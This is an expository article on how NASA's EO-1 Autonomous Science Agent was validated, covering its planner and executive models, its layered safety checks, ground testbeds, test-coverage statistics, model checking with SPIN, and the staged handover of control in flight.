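# How NASA's EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent was validated and kept safe

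## The EO-1 agent and its layers of safety checks

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) on 21 November 2000 to test new instruments for imaging land from orbit. By January 2002 the satellite had surpassed its original goals, and NASA extended the mission. A team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), with partners at the Goddard Space Flight Center and several companies and universities, then added software that chose what to observe, planned the observation and commanded the spacecraft without waiting for instructions from the ground. The team named it the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) and called it an "agent", a program that acts on its own readings of its surroundings. The agent controlled EO-1 experimentally from 2003 and became its primary operations system in November 2004, according to *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood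 and colleagues, 2006).

The satellite had two main imagers. The Advanced Land Imager (ALI) was smaller and cheaper than the Landsat satellites' imagers but took comparable pictures. Hyperion recorded light from each 30-metre patch of ground in 220 wavelength bands, from visible light into the infrared, and a typical image covered 7.5 by 42 kilometres. The agent's image-analysis programs could receive only Hyperion's data, and they used just 12 of the 220 bands because the onboard computer had so little processing power.

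Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, illustrated the agent's working cycle with Mount Etna. The ground team sends up a list of volcanoes to watch. The agent schedules and takes a Hyperion image of Etna, reads part of it from the data recorder into memory, and looks for pixels hot enough to be lava. If it finds fresh activity, it requests and plans another image on a later pass; otherwise, it does not send the image to Earth. Active lava typically covers 5 to 30 pixels in an image of 256 by 1,024, so sending only those pixels reduces the data at least a thousandfold. Similar programs looked for floods, ice break-up and cloud.

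Most of the record of how this software was validated is in four documents written by the team that validated it. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues, 2003) set out a plan before the agent flew, and *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) described the process as carried out. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) examined faults that occurred in flight. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* (NASA JPL, 2005) collected the test results, the flight record and a longer list of faults. Because all four come from one team, their agreement is weak evidence, and their differences deserve closer attention.

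### Why validation was hard

Before the agent, people chose EO-1's targets one to two weeks ahead and built each command sequence by hand. According to NASA JPL, autonomy cut the reaction time from several days to several hours. A person could have used much of the time saved to review the sequence before the spacecraft ran it.

People also could not watch the agent closely once it was running. Cichy and colleagues wrote that a satellite in EO-1's kind of orbit has eight ten-minute contacts with the ground each day. NASA JPL counted about five a day for EO-1 itself, but elsewhere in the same report it put contacts three hours apart, which makes eight. At ten minutes each, that is between 50 and 80 minutes of contact a day.

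The agent sent down little data during its brief contacts with the ground. *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent*, a 2004 conference paper by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, lists a handful of packets of 40 to 350 bytes, one for each part of the software, written when something changed or every 30 to 60 seconds. Operators saw these live during a contact. Packets stored between contacts reached them about 24 hours later, or perhaps four hours later in an emergency. The spacecraft also held fuller log files, but someone had to request each one by hand. The planning program's 248-byte packet recorded the problem it had picked to fix and the fix it had used, but not the alternatives it had passed over. Chien and colleagues acknowledged in their 2005 article that if the planning program had fallen into an endless loop, the team could not have told where in the code it was stuck.

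The third difficulty was limited computing power. The agent had about 4 MIPS (million instructions per second), compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for a desktop computer of the time. A fully detailed plan for one week would have needed about 224 megabytes of memory, but the planning program had only 32. The team therefore had it plan the week in outline and fill in the detail only for the hours just ahead. The team also had no money to rewrite the program for a slow processor. According to NASA JPL, it instead simplified the program's description of the spacecraft to track only a handful of resources. A planner can check a plan only against what its description contains, so every simplification made for speed also reduced the range of problems this safety layer could catch.

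### What counted as safe

Tran and colleagues defined agent safety as "ensuring the health and continued operation of the spacecraft", the same words used in the 2003 plan. This definition doesn't cover the quality of the science, so an agent that lost every image but kept EO-1 healthy and operating would still have counted as safe.

The team had little time or money for testing, so it had to decide what to test for. Cichy and colleagues called a missed image an "unfortunate although tolerable failure" but treated any failure that endangered the satellite as unacceptable. This ranking simplified the design a good deal, because in most situations the agent could drop an observation if it was unclear whether it was safe.

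Withholding a command may be dangerous once an instrument is on or its cover is open, because the instrument can overheat or end up facing the sun. So the agent needed some rules that issued commands as well as checks that blocked them.

### One request, from plan to command

Suppose the image analysis finds lava and requests a second picture. The request goes first to the planner, a program named CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). Spacecraft planning was traditionally done on the ground, and *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) traced CASPER's core to a ground planning system. The planner works from a model, a written description of the spacecraft's states, resources, activities and limits. It adds the new observation to the schedule, projects the spacecraft's state forward and checks for conflicts,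 which are points where the plan would break one of the model's limits. For example, two observations might together draw more power than the satellite has at that moment. The planner picks one conflict, tries a repair such as moving or deleting an activity, and checks again, repeating this until no conflicts remain.

This takes tens of minutes. If conditions change afterwards, the planner can revise the future part of the schedule and may delete low-priority requests to make room. Shortly before an activity is due, the planner locks it and hands it on, and can no longer withdraw it. The planner's model left out some tasks that were handled on the ground. Ground software calculated when EO-1 would pass over each target, and ground staff managed the momentum of the reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft, because EO-1 had three of them instead of four and the procedure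 was complicated.

The locked activity arrives at the executive, a program named SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), which works on a scale of seconds. A single planned activity may expand into tens or hundreds of spacecraft commands. The executive keeps a database of the satellite's current state, drawn from a stream of engineering data that Tran and colleagues put at four readings a second, and it consults that database three times for each command:

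- Before sending the command, it confirms that the prerequisites hold. The communications system must be in the right mode, for instance, and the battery must have enough charge to keep a safe margin.
- After sending it, it confirms that the spacecraft received the command.
- After a set delay, it confirms that the expected effect has occurred.

If a prerequisite is missing, the executive can usually delay the command, but not indefinitely, because later steps in the sequence depend on it. If a critical command fails, the executive typically retries it. If it still fails, the database never shows the expected change, and the planner may replan after comparing the database with its own predictions. The two programs therefore check different things. The planner has a forecast of the coming hours, while the executive has a more detailed picture of the present and generally no forecast.

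Commands that pass the executive's checks go through the software bridge, the only path from the agent to the rest of the spacecraft. The bridge translates a specified set of the agent's messages into commands that EO-1's original control software accepts. The team's papers describe no further check of a command's safety at this point. The bridge also gave operators an off switch, which they could use to block the agent's commands while it kept running, or to shut down part or all of the agent. The 2003 plan also mentioned a switch from "shadow" to "active" mode. Because the bridge was the only path, the off switch was simple and hard to bypass, but an operator reacting to trouble could use it only during a contact, and the agent might run for hours between contacts.

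The last layer is the flight software, which had run EO-1 since before the agent existed. It treats the agent's commands like live commands from the ground. Its fault protection rejects commands that would endanger the spacecraft, for example by aborting a turn that would point the imagers at the sun. It also compares readings such as temperature with fixed thresholds. When it detects a hazardous state, it runs a prepared sequence that stabilises the satellite until people can investigate. If power runs too low, it shuts down the science instruments and other non-essential equipment and turns the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible.

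EO-1 had two identical processors, one that handled commands and data for the whole spacecraft and one for the data recorder, the WARP (Wideband Advanced Recorder Processor). As another layer of safety, the team ran the agent on the recorder's processor so that a crash or runaway calculation would not stop the main computer. NASA JPL reported that in November 2003 the agent's workload caused the recorder's processor to reset during an observation, and a monitor on the main processor switched the recorder off. Separate hardware contains this kind of failure, but it doesn't protect against a bad command from an agent that is running normally, because that command reaches the main processor like any other.

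### How redundant the checks were

NASA JPL described the design as "triple redundant safety checks" and gave these checks as one of three reasons why the risk to EO-1 was acceptable. The team's own accounts support a weaker claim than "triple redundant", which strictly means that three layers guard against each hazard and that any one of them would be enough.

The 2005 article by Chien and colleagues says that the team put safety constraints into all the layers "where feasible", so some constraints may have been in only one or two. Certain hazards had more than three safeguards, because operators also reviewed command sequences for particular dangers. The layers were not fully independent, because the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. A wrong limit in that model could therefore appear in both programs.

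Fault protection was the one truly separate layer, because other people had written it earlier for other purposes. Cichy and colleagues wrote, as the 2003 plan had, that it was "not foolproof". They concluded that the agent should never command EO-1 into a hazardous situation, even one from which fault protection should be able to rescue it. That left the planner and the executive with most of the responsibility for keeping the spacecraft safe.

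The most damaging evidence concerns the executive, whose three checks depend on fresh data about the spacecraft's state. NASA JPL reported that these data arrived at a varying rate, so the executive could not run every check on every command, and the team left out several checks entirely for time-critical commands. An image typically took eight seconds, and according to the 2005 article, the spacecraft's subsystems sent data packets every one to eight seconds. Waiting for confirmation at each step could therefore have used up the whole observation.

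Without those checks, according to NASA JPL, the executive lost its ability to issue "safe" commands and behaved much like the stored command sequences that EO-1 had always run. That had some merit as a fallback, since the satellite had flown on such sequences for three years. But people had prepared those sequences, while the agent's sequences relied on the planner's model for much of that human judgement. NASA JPL did not state which commands lost their checks or how many. In the same year, Tran and colleagues described the three checks without mentioning the exception. Even a check that remained could fail for a related reason. In August 2004, one let a command through because the database did not yet match the spacecraft's state.

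"Triple redundant" is a fair description of the architecture, but it overstates the protection for some individual commands. Time-critical commands relied largely on the planner's model before execution and fault protection afterwards.

This makes the accuracy of the models a safety question, and the design made that accuracy harder to validate. The planner and the executive each had a separate model of EO-1, in a different form, so the team had to get both right and keep them consistent with each other. In their 2004 conference paper, Chien and colleagues compared this design with a system then under development at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which planning and execution shared one model, and acknowledged that a single model would be easier to validate. They had kept two for flexibility, because the planner's form suited reasoning about limits over many hours, while the executive's suited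 step-by-step procedures that had to respond in seconds.

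## How the spacecraft models were built and reviewed

The team adapted an existing planner and executive to EO-1, and Cichy and colleagues described both as mature, tested software. The team had first intended them for the Air Force's Techsat-21, a radar mission that never flew. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports that the move to EO-1 changed the instrument and the image analysis but not the basic architecture. The team still had to build a model of EO-1 for each program, and most of the development effort went into these two models.

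Much of the risk lay in the spacecraft models. Cichy and colleagues warned that an inaccurate model could make the agent miss observations or, at worst, issue unsafe commands. NASA JPL reported that modelling errors later became the most common kind of fault in flight.

Chien and colleagues found that keeping this knowledge in models, separate from the program code, made it easier to validate because more of the team could read it. Models were also easier to correct, because changing one meant sending up a file and restarting the agent, whereas changing the code meant patching a program in orbit, which was slow and error-prone.

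### A forecast and a record of the present

The two models contained many of the same facts, including each subsystem's operating modes, the valid command sequences, and each command's requirements and effects. They differed mainly in how they handled time.

The planner's model described activities together with the states and resources they affected. The planner could use it to project, for instance, how full the data recorder would be after the next few images, and whether EO-1 had to send data down before taking them. The executive's model consisted of scripts, rules and a database. A script was a procedure such as "do A, then B, wait for condition C, then do D". A rule ran a script when the spacecraft's state changed in a particular way. Each database record held one current value, such as a sensor reading or an instrument's mode.

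The planner's forecasts depended on accurate figures, but even a basic one such as the recorder's capacity could be uncertain. *Mission Operations with Autonomy* (Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, 2004) gave it as 45 gigabits, enough for about nine images. A paper by Cichy and colleagues from the same month put the limit at five images. The lower figure may have allowed for longer recordings or a reserve, but neither paper explains the difference. If the lower limit was right, a planner using the higher one could schedule four images that the recorder had no room for.

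### From past operations to a model

The team modelled one type of goal at a time. It began with simple ones, such as calibrating an instrument, and moved on to observations, downlinks and spacecraft turns.

For each goal, the team first listed the activities required, using operations documents, engineering reports and records of images that EO-1 had already taken. Tran's *ASE EO-1 Demo* lists the activities for an image of the volcano Kilauea. The agent set the speed of the reaction wheels, turned the spacecraft, prepared the power for both imagers, started the recorder and collected the image. After collecting an image in the flight tests that Rabideau and colleagues described, the agent turned EO-1 back towards Earth, brought the wheels to rest, sent the image down and erased it from the recorder.

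Before the agent took over, a mission planner at Goddard assembled these steps with a scheduling program, which flagged conflicts for the planner to resolve by hand. The resulting sequence did not record the reasons for each step. For example, a reaction wheel is less steady while it reverses direction, which can shake the spacecraft while it takes an image. Ground staff therefore set the wheels spinning before a group of images, but the sequence contained only the wheel command.

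Ground software calculated the settings for each turn from where EO-1 was pointing beforehand and how fast its wheels were spinning. If the agent changed the order of the images, those settings would no longer apply. To simplify this, the team assumed that EO-1 would always turn back to face straight down after an image, and that the agent would prepare the wheels before every image and bring them to rest afterwards. Every turn then began from the same state, so the settings still applied if the agent reordered the images. Rabideau and colleagues accepted that some of the extra turns and wheel commands would be unnecessary.

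With the activities listed, the team looked for the constraints on them in three kinds of document:

- EO-1's formal operations procedures supplied limits such as the longest time an instrument could stay on without overheating, which was 19 minutes for Hyperion and 60 for the Advanced Land Imager.
- Spreadsheets from the operations team gave the timing between activities. The start of a downlink, for instance, often depended on when the ground station would gain or lose the spacecraft's signal.
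- Fault-protection documents listed the monitors that watched for dangerous readings. The team reasoned that acceptable operations should never trigger one, so each monitor pointed to a limit that the models should respect.

This method depended on complete documents, and the documents had at least one gap. While investigating the recorder's shutdown in November 2003, the team found a fault response that the available flight software documentation did not mention. Chien and colleagues wrote that only inspecting the code had revealed it. The team learned some of what the documents left out through direct contact with the people who flew EO-1. JPL staff spent long periods at Goddard watching operations, which the team said gave it a detailed understanding of the spacecraft's constraints.

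### Comparing the models with real commands

The team then tested the models by giving the planner past EO-1 science requests and comparing the command sequences it generated with those the ground team had sent for the same requests. If two commands appeared in a different order, the model might lack a constraint on one or both. Staff from several areas of operations, including navigation and instruments, reviewed the comparisons.

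The ground team also supplied the engineering data that EO-1 had recorded while running the original sequences. The modellers compared these data with the commands to see which states had changed and exactly when. They could also play the data back into a ground copy of the agent, so that it received the spacecraft's real responses instead of simulated ones. Each mismatch pointed to a possible error, and the team repeated the cycle several times until the model matched the records.

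This was probably the strongest evidence of the models' correctness that could be gathered on the ground, because the sequences and recordings came from outside the agent's software. But matching them could not show that a model was complete. EO-1's operators had avoided dangerous combinations of commands, so their sequences contained few examples of what the agent must not do. A model could also put the commands for an old request in the right order without containing the rule that made that order necessary. The recordings held only the effects of commands that the ground team had chosen, so if the agent chose different ones, there was no real response to play back.

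### Tabletop reviews

EO-1's engineers and operators, who had about three years' experience flying the satellite, also went through the models on paper to find wrong parameters and assumptions. The team called these sessions tabletop reviews. In the 2003 plan, Chien and colleagues wrote that the reviews "were conducted (or are planned)", so some had probably not yet taken place. A year later, Cichy and colleagues wrote that the reviewers' experience had "verified that no incorrect parameters or assumptions were represented in the model".

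In July 2004 the agent failed to start a downlink because the executive's model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the correct level before the executive could switch the transceiver on, but those readings are valid only once it is on. Tran and colleagues blamed the lack of a realistic testbed, since theirs had no transceiver and its simulated readings always stayed at their "on" values.

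The testbed explains why simulation missed the error, but not why the other checks did. A reviewer who knew the transceiver well could in principle have spotted the impossible condition on paper. Playing back a real downlink might also have exposed it, but the recordings Tran and colleagues described came from science observations and may not have covered that step. Neither they nor Cichy and colleagues reported how many errors each kind of check caught, so it is hard to judge how much the tabletop reviews added.

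### Two hazards and their safeguards

The tabletop reviewers checked whether the models described EO-1 correctly. In a separate safety review, specialists in each subsystem, including power, navigation, the recorder and Hyperion, looked for ways the agent could damage the spacecraft. They studied a description of the agent and the commands it could issue, and listed the potential hazards. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards at four levels: ground operations, the planner, the executive and the flight software. According to the 2003 plan, the team adopted every safeguard it could build "with reasonable effort" and scheduled each for testing.

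The team's papers give two hazards as samples.

| Level | An instrument stays on too long and overheats | An instrument is exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Find the turn-off command that follows each turn-on command, and verify that the gap is within the limit | Verify where the spacecraft is pointing whenever the instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Plan the turn-on and turn-off together, within the limit | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed |
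| Executive | Time how long the instrument has been on, and turn it off if the limit passes | Block any turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the spacecraft into its safe state if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

The safeguards against overheating covered different failures. The planner's pairing prevented schedules that lacked a turn-off command. If the schedule was correct but the turn-off command failed, the executive's timer could issue another. The executive shared a processor with the rest of the agent, so a crash there could stop the timer, but the flight software ran on the main processor and could still act. Tran and colleagues wrote that the flight software monitored Hyperion's temperature and began a shutdown when it passed a maximum. That safeguard would have worked even if the 19-minute limit in the models had been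 wrong, because it responded to the temperature directly.

To protect the instruments from the sun, the planner and the executive required EO-1 to face Earth when the instrument covers opened and not to turn until they closed. This rule was stricter than the hazard required, but it was simple because neither the planner nor the executive had to calculate where the sun was. It did depend on knowing whether the covers were open. In June 2005, the executive found them open before a turn and closed them first. The flight software's safeguard took account of the sun's direction, so it could still act if the simpler rule failed.

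The operations safeguards worked best when people could see a sequence before it ran. If the agent replanned between contacts, people could not inspect the new commands in advance. The 2003 plan included ground checks of the agent's sequences during full deployment, but these checks relied on data sent down by the spacecraft. The first of the four safeguards could therefore become a check after the event for observations the agent added itself.

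### Checks generated from the planner's model

The team generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model because writing each shared constraint twice by hand risked mismatches. The translation worked for certain types of constraint. If an activity used a resource, the generated check confirmed that enough was available. If it needed a particular state, the check confirmed that state. If the planner's model put steps in a fixed order, the generated script enforced that order.

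The recorder, for example, could hold no more than 63 files. In the planner's model, the activity that starts a recording reserves the number of new files it will create. The generated check adds that number to the files already on the recorder and allows the recording only if the total is 63 or less. Suppose the recorder holds 60 files and an observation needs four. The planner may have approved the observation because an earlier downlink was due to free some space. If that downlink failed, the total would be 64 and the executive would block the recording.

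A generated check can be useful even though it repeats the planner's rule, because it applies the rule to the spacecraft's actual state instead of a forecast. Generating the check also keeps the two models consistent when someone changes a limit. However, it cannot test whether the limit itself is correct. If the recorder's true maximum were 50 files, both programs would accept a 60th, and their agreement would make the wrong limit look correct. Two engineers writing the constraint separately might have disagreed and exposed the error, but this would have taken more work and introduced more accidental differences. The team had some protection from outside both models, including fault protection and a ground-test safety monitor built by developers who had no knowledge of either model.

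A published example shows how generating a script from a model can copy an inconsistency. Both the 2003 plan and the 2004 paper by Cichy and colleagues include the planner's model for calibrating Hyperion and the executive script generated from it. According to the explanatory text and the code comments, the instrument cover must be open for the calibration, but the code in both the model and the script requires it to be "closed".

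This discrepancy in the papers doesn't prove that there was an error in flight. The code may have been right and the comments wrong, since a dark calibration measures an instrument's output with no light entering it, and NASA JPL recorded that the agent successfully commanded one in October 2003. The example may also have been altered for publication. None of the 14 faults that NASA JPL described in detail involved this condition, although the agent had about 25 in all. Comparing the planner's model with the executive's script would not have revealed the discrepancy, because both contain the same comment and the same requirement. Finding it would have required a careful reading or a comparison with a calibration that EO-1 had performed.

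## Testing the agent on the ground

The comparisons with past operations covered only commands that people had already chosen. Cichy and colleagues wrote that this was not enough, because the team also had to show that the commands the agent generated for itself would never endanger EO-1. They set out to test three properties:

- The planner's plans fit both its own model and the executive's.
- The executive issues no command that breaks a constraint of the spacecraft.
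- Both models contain the spacecraft's real operational and safety limits.

These tests covered only the planner and the executive. Most used a simulator in place of the flight software and the hardware, because engineers had already tested the flight software under a separate, more conventional plan.

### Why the team could not test every case

Conventional flight software runs a known set of command sequences, so engineers can test each one before flight, but the agent could generate sequences that nobody had seen.

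Each test case covered seven simulated days. It specified the spacecraft's condition when the agent took control, such as whether the instrument covers were closed and how many files the recorder held. It also specified the mission, including the number of images to take and when a ground station would be in view. Chien and colleagues counted 38 of these parameters in their 2003 plan. With just two values for each, one normal and one faulty, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion.

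A year later, Cichy and colleagues put the number of possible test cases at 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion. Their table has 14 mission parameters instead of 16 because it no longer lists when a target comes into view and for how long. At the two hours per run allowed in the 2003 plan, even this smaller set would take one computer about 16 million years. Neither figure includes changes in the spacecraft's condition during a run.

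### Choosing which cases to run

The 2003 plan allowed two months for testing. The team expected to spend two-thirds of that time evaluating results and repeating earlier tests after software changes. The remaining time was enough for about 2,400 new runs.

The team chose test cases by varying a normal mission. EO-1's engineers and operators supplied the expected value of each parameter, and the team added the two ends of the acceptable range and two extremes where failure was likely. For the length of an image, the ranges that Cichy and colleagues published imply values of 0, 3, 8, 13 and 60 seconds.

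One set of test cases in the 2003 plan changed a single parameter at a time. The set had 153 cases, made up of four unusual values for each of 38 parameters and one entirely normal case. If a case failed, the team would know which parameter to investigate.

Some faults appear only when two unusual conditions coincide, such as a long image and a nearly full recorder. The 38 parameters form 703 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 17,575 combinations. Testing each one separately would have taken about seven times the number of runs available. The team planned to use fewer than 100 test cases through a combinatorial method, which works because each test case sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 combinations. Covering all 17,575 would take at least 25 test cases, and a good design can come reasonably close to that minimum. However, a fault that required three particular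 conditions could still go undetected.

It is unclear whether the team ever ran the pairwise tests. The 2004 paper by Cichy and colleagues does not mention them, although its reference list still includes the paper on the combinatorial method. NASA JPL described them in 2005, but in wording carried over from the 2003 plan, which still put them in the future. The 2004 paper describes three sets of cases instead:

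- Baseline cases ran the normal mission. The agent typically took five images, sent them down and cleared the recorder.
- Stochastic cases chose parameter values at random from a bell curve around the normal value. About 95% fell within the normal or acceptable range, and the team shifted the curve to produce more extreme cases.
- Environmental cases also changed how the simulated spacecraft responded during a run. The simulator could alter any parameter at any moment, even when the agent had not commanded anything.

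The team could have used the environmental cases to simulate the dangerous faults listed in its safety review. In 2003, Chien and colleagues wrote that such tests were in development. NASA JPL repeated this two years later, when the agent was already running EO-1 full time. Cichy and colleagues mentioned only small unexpected changes. This gap is more serious than the doubt about the pairwise tests, because simulating those faults would have tested the safeguards directly.

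The idea of varying a normal mission came from the Remote Agent, software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999. Its developers had faced the same problem, and Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) argued in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that testing every path through such software was not feasible. They recommended combining test scenarios with checks of the models. According to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, running variations, mostly on fast, simple testbeds, exposed 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months. The final rehearsals found only minor problems.

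### Testbeds and release thresholds

Testbeds are ground computers that imitate the spacecraft with varying accuracy. Most of the EO-1 tests ran on ordinary workstations, which were fast and readily available. Workstations could be used to test the models but not the timing, and many software faults appeared only with the flight operating system and processor. The testbeds most like EO-1 had the same type of 12 MHz processor and ran its flight software, but they could run only in real time.

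Cichy and colleagues reported that automated tests simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months of validation. At seven days per case, six years is about 313 full cases, far fewer than the 2,400 runs in the 2003 plan.

Each version of the software had to run for a minimum time on each kind of testbed without an identified failure before the team cleared it for flight. The last column of the table shows how often failures could still occur after such a run.

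| Testbed | Number in 2004 | What it reproduced | Failure-free time required | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris and Linux workstations | 12 | The models, but not flight timing | 1 simulated year | Up to 3 a year |
| Single-board computers | 10 | The flight operating system | 1 month | Up to 3 a month |
| Flight testbeds | 4 | On three of them, EO-1's flight software and type of processor | 1 week | Up to 3 a week |

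These rates follow from a standard statistical rule and do not appear in the team's papers. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in time *T* is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A run of length *T* without failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*T* on the failure rate. The most realistic testbeds had the shortest required time, so they provided the weakest statistical evidence.

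The Remote Agent shows how little a clean test run guarantees. Havelund and colleagues reported that more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed a timing error. By the same rule, that error could still have occurred once every 100 hours, a chance of about one in five on any given day. In flight, it blocked the Remote Agent's executive within 24 hours.

The rule also holds only if the tests resemble flight. EO-1's agent had about 25 faults in 22 months of flight, or nearly 14 a year, while the workstation tests gave an upper bound of 3 a year. The comparison is rough, because the flight count includes operators' mistakes and many minor faults, but the higher rate is what one would expect if the tests differed from flight in important ways.

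### How the team judged a test run

A run passed only if it violated no spacecraft, operations or safety constraint. On the workstations and single-board computers, a simulator checked the timing, states and resources of each activity against the planner's model. The simulator could not detect a wrong limit in that model, and neither could the executive's generated checks.

The separately written safety monitor filled part of this gap by reading the actual spacecraft commands that the agent issued. For each constraint, it used a state machine, a small program that tracks which condition the spacecraft should be in after each command. For the rule against turning with open covers, such a program could record each command to open or close the covers and report any turn commanded while they were open. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect.

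The monitor was a stronger check than the simulator because it was not affected by errors in the models. But its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews, so if the reviewers had missed a hazard or written down a wrong limit, the monitor would not have caught the mistake.

The flight testbeds used another simulator, VirtualSat, developed independently of the agent's software. It represented EO-1 subsystem by subsystem and included states and resources that neither of the agent's models covered, so tests with it could reveal side effects that the modellers had left out.

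Other software checked for crashes and checked whether the agent had achieved its goals. People also examined the tests that led directly to a flight. About a week before each flight experiment, NASA JPL reported, the JPL and EO-1 teams agreed on a scenario and ran it several times on a flight testbed. They checked that the plan was free of conflicts and that the executive sent its commands on time and in a safe order. They also recorded how long each step took so they could compare it with the flight afterwards.

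### What the testbeds missed

These checks relied on simulated hardware, which sometimes behaved differently from the spacecraft's and caused at least one false alarm. During ground tests of one kind of downlink, EO-1's main processor reset, which had never happened in flight. The agent's commands matched the usual sequence, and engineers eventually reproduced the reset using ordinary ground commands without the agent. The team concluded that the testbed had caused the reset and went ahead with the flight test, which succeeded.

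More often, tests on the simulated hardware missed a real fault. In September 2003, during the first attempt to test the agent aboard EO-1, the team sent a harmless command to each subsystem. The Advanced Land Imager rejected its command because the agent's software had set some fields incorrectly. The testbed used a simulated imager, which did not check a field that the real one required. The team corrected both the agent and the simulator.

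Later flights showed that the instruments received the command to start collecting data several seconds after the agent sent it, a long delay for an image that typically took eight seconds. Ground tests, in which VirtualSat simulated the instruments' responses, had not shown the delay. After several flights confirmed it, the team changed the executive's model so that the executive sent the command earlier. The team also had to guess how long the image-analysis programs would take on EO-1, and replaced its guesses with measured times after the flights.

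The testbeds had also missed the faulty transceiver rule that blocked a downlink in July 2004. NASA JPL dated this fault to 14 July and Tran and colleagues to 15 July. The executive's other rules limited the harm by preventing it from erasing the recorder before the downlink had finished. Operators then sent the images down by hand, and the team then removed the faulty rule.

In February 2005, the recorder's processor reset while the agent had nothing scheduled. A program that summarised hot spots in an image had written its results to the wrong place in memory, over data that the planner needed. The team had tested this program on the ground, but the testbed had no recorder and therefore no valid image data, so the fault did not appear there.

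All four faults involved equipment that the testbeds lacked. VirtualSat's independence could keep it from repeating the agent's mistakes, but its developers still had to know how the real equipment behaved. NASA JPL and Tran and colleagues both wrote that many modelling errors were missed because EO-1 had no high-fidelity testbed, and that the simulators built instead contained several wrong assumptions. Yet the same NASA JPL report rated the EO-1 flight testbeds as "high" fidelity. Both statements can be true only if the rating refers to the processor and flight software, since the testbeds lacked the instruments, transceiver and recorder.

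The testbeds missed these faults because they lacked the hardware involved. None of the faults harmed the satellite, but a dangerous fault that depended on the same hardware could have escaped them too.

### Formal verification as an alternative

Cichy and colleagues relied on reviews and tests instead of mathematical proof, and called their validation methods "informal". Model checking, one formal alternative, uses a program to explore the states that a model of the system can reach and look for any that break a stated rule. If the program explores all of them and finds no violation, the rule holds for that model. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there.

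Few tools for validating planners were ready when EO-1's agent flew. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors in planning systems were in the models, but that very few tools existed to validate those models. Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* using the SPIN model checker on planners that NASA had until then tested mainly by running them.

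Havelund and colleagues had already used SPIN in 1997 to check part of the Remote Agent's executive, and found five errors. In one, a program checked for new events and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any event that arrived after the check but before it slept. The error that blocked the executive in flight two years later had the same pattern, but was in a part of the code that the researchers had not checked. Ordinary tests rarely produce such exact timing, whereas a model checker such as SPIN can try every order of events.

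Other JPL researchers later applied SPIN to EO-1. *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, describes a tool that translates a planner's model into SPIN's language. The researchers illustrated the method with a small model of a rover that drills a hole and sends back the results. They used SPIN to check the claim that no plan could end with a transmission, so any counterexample would be a plan that did. SPIN returned one in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled. The model did not require the data buffer to be full before transmission, so the researchers added that condition.

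EO-1's model had about 7,300 lines and more than 100 activities. Its designers were concerned that one activity might write data to the recorder while another was reading from it. SPIN searched 2.5 billion states and found no such conflict. The search took 2.6 days on one processor and eight hours on eight processors. According to Havelund and colleagues, the usual method was to inspect about 100 plans by hand.

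This was good evidence that the particular conflict would not occur, but it was not proof. The search used a memory-saving method that skips some states, and the translation left out durations, priorities and non-whole numbers. The search also checked only the planner's model, not the planner's code or the executive.

Checking the planner's model would probably not have caught any of the four faults above. The imager's rejected command and the memory error were in software outside that model, and the translation could not represent the instruments' delay. The transceiver rule was in the executive's model. A similar check of that model might have revealed that the transceiver could never switch on, but only if someone had first specified in the checker that the transceiver's readings were invalid until it was on.

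Model checking would have helped most in showing that the agent followed its models during unusual combinations of events, which the team's tests sampled sparsely. But it would have taken a lot of work. The Remote Agent researchers spent about 12 person-weeks translating part of one program by hand, and the EO-1 team had planned only two months for all its testing.

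## Handing over control in flight, and the faults that followed

Ground tests could show that the agent followed its models, but only the real spacecraft could fully test the models. In 2003, Chien and colleagues therefore planned to hand over control in four stages. The table compares their plan with the flights.

| Stage | Plan | Flight record |
|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | May 2003: the executive reads live data on EO-1, but the software bridge blocks its commands and operators inspect them | 23 May 2003: the executive ran on EO-1 and sent commands |
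| Ground-made plans | May 2003: the planner and executive generate commands on a testbed, and the team sends them up | 21 July to 13 August 2003: EO-1 ran four such sequences |
| Shadow operation | June 2003: the planner and executive both run on EO-1 with their commands blocked | No flight recorded |
| Full control | July 2003: the bridge lets the commands through, and the ground team checks them afterwards | 29 October 2003: first calibration; 8 January 2004: first image |

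Most of the flight dates come from a log that NASA JPL published. It begins with a successful test of the cloud-detection program on 22 March 2003, before the first of the four stages.

For the plans made on the ground, the team ran the agent on a workstation with a simulation of an upcoming orbit, captured its commands and added them to that day's normal upload. Rabideau and colleagues reported that EO-1's original software executed the commands without trouble.

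The executive's test in May 2003 was more ambitious than planned. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues reported in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the executive's commands carried out a dark calibration of Hyperion, although the plan had been for the bridge to block them.

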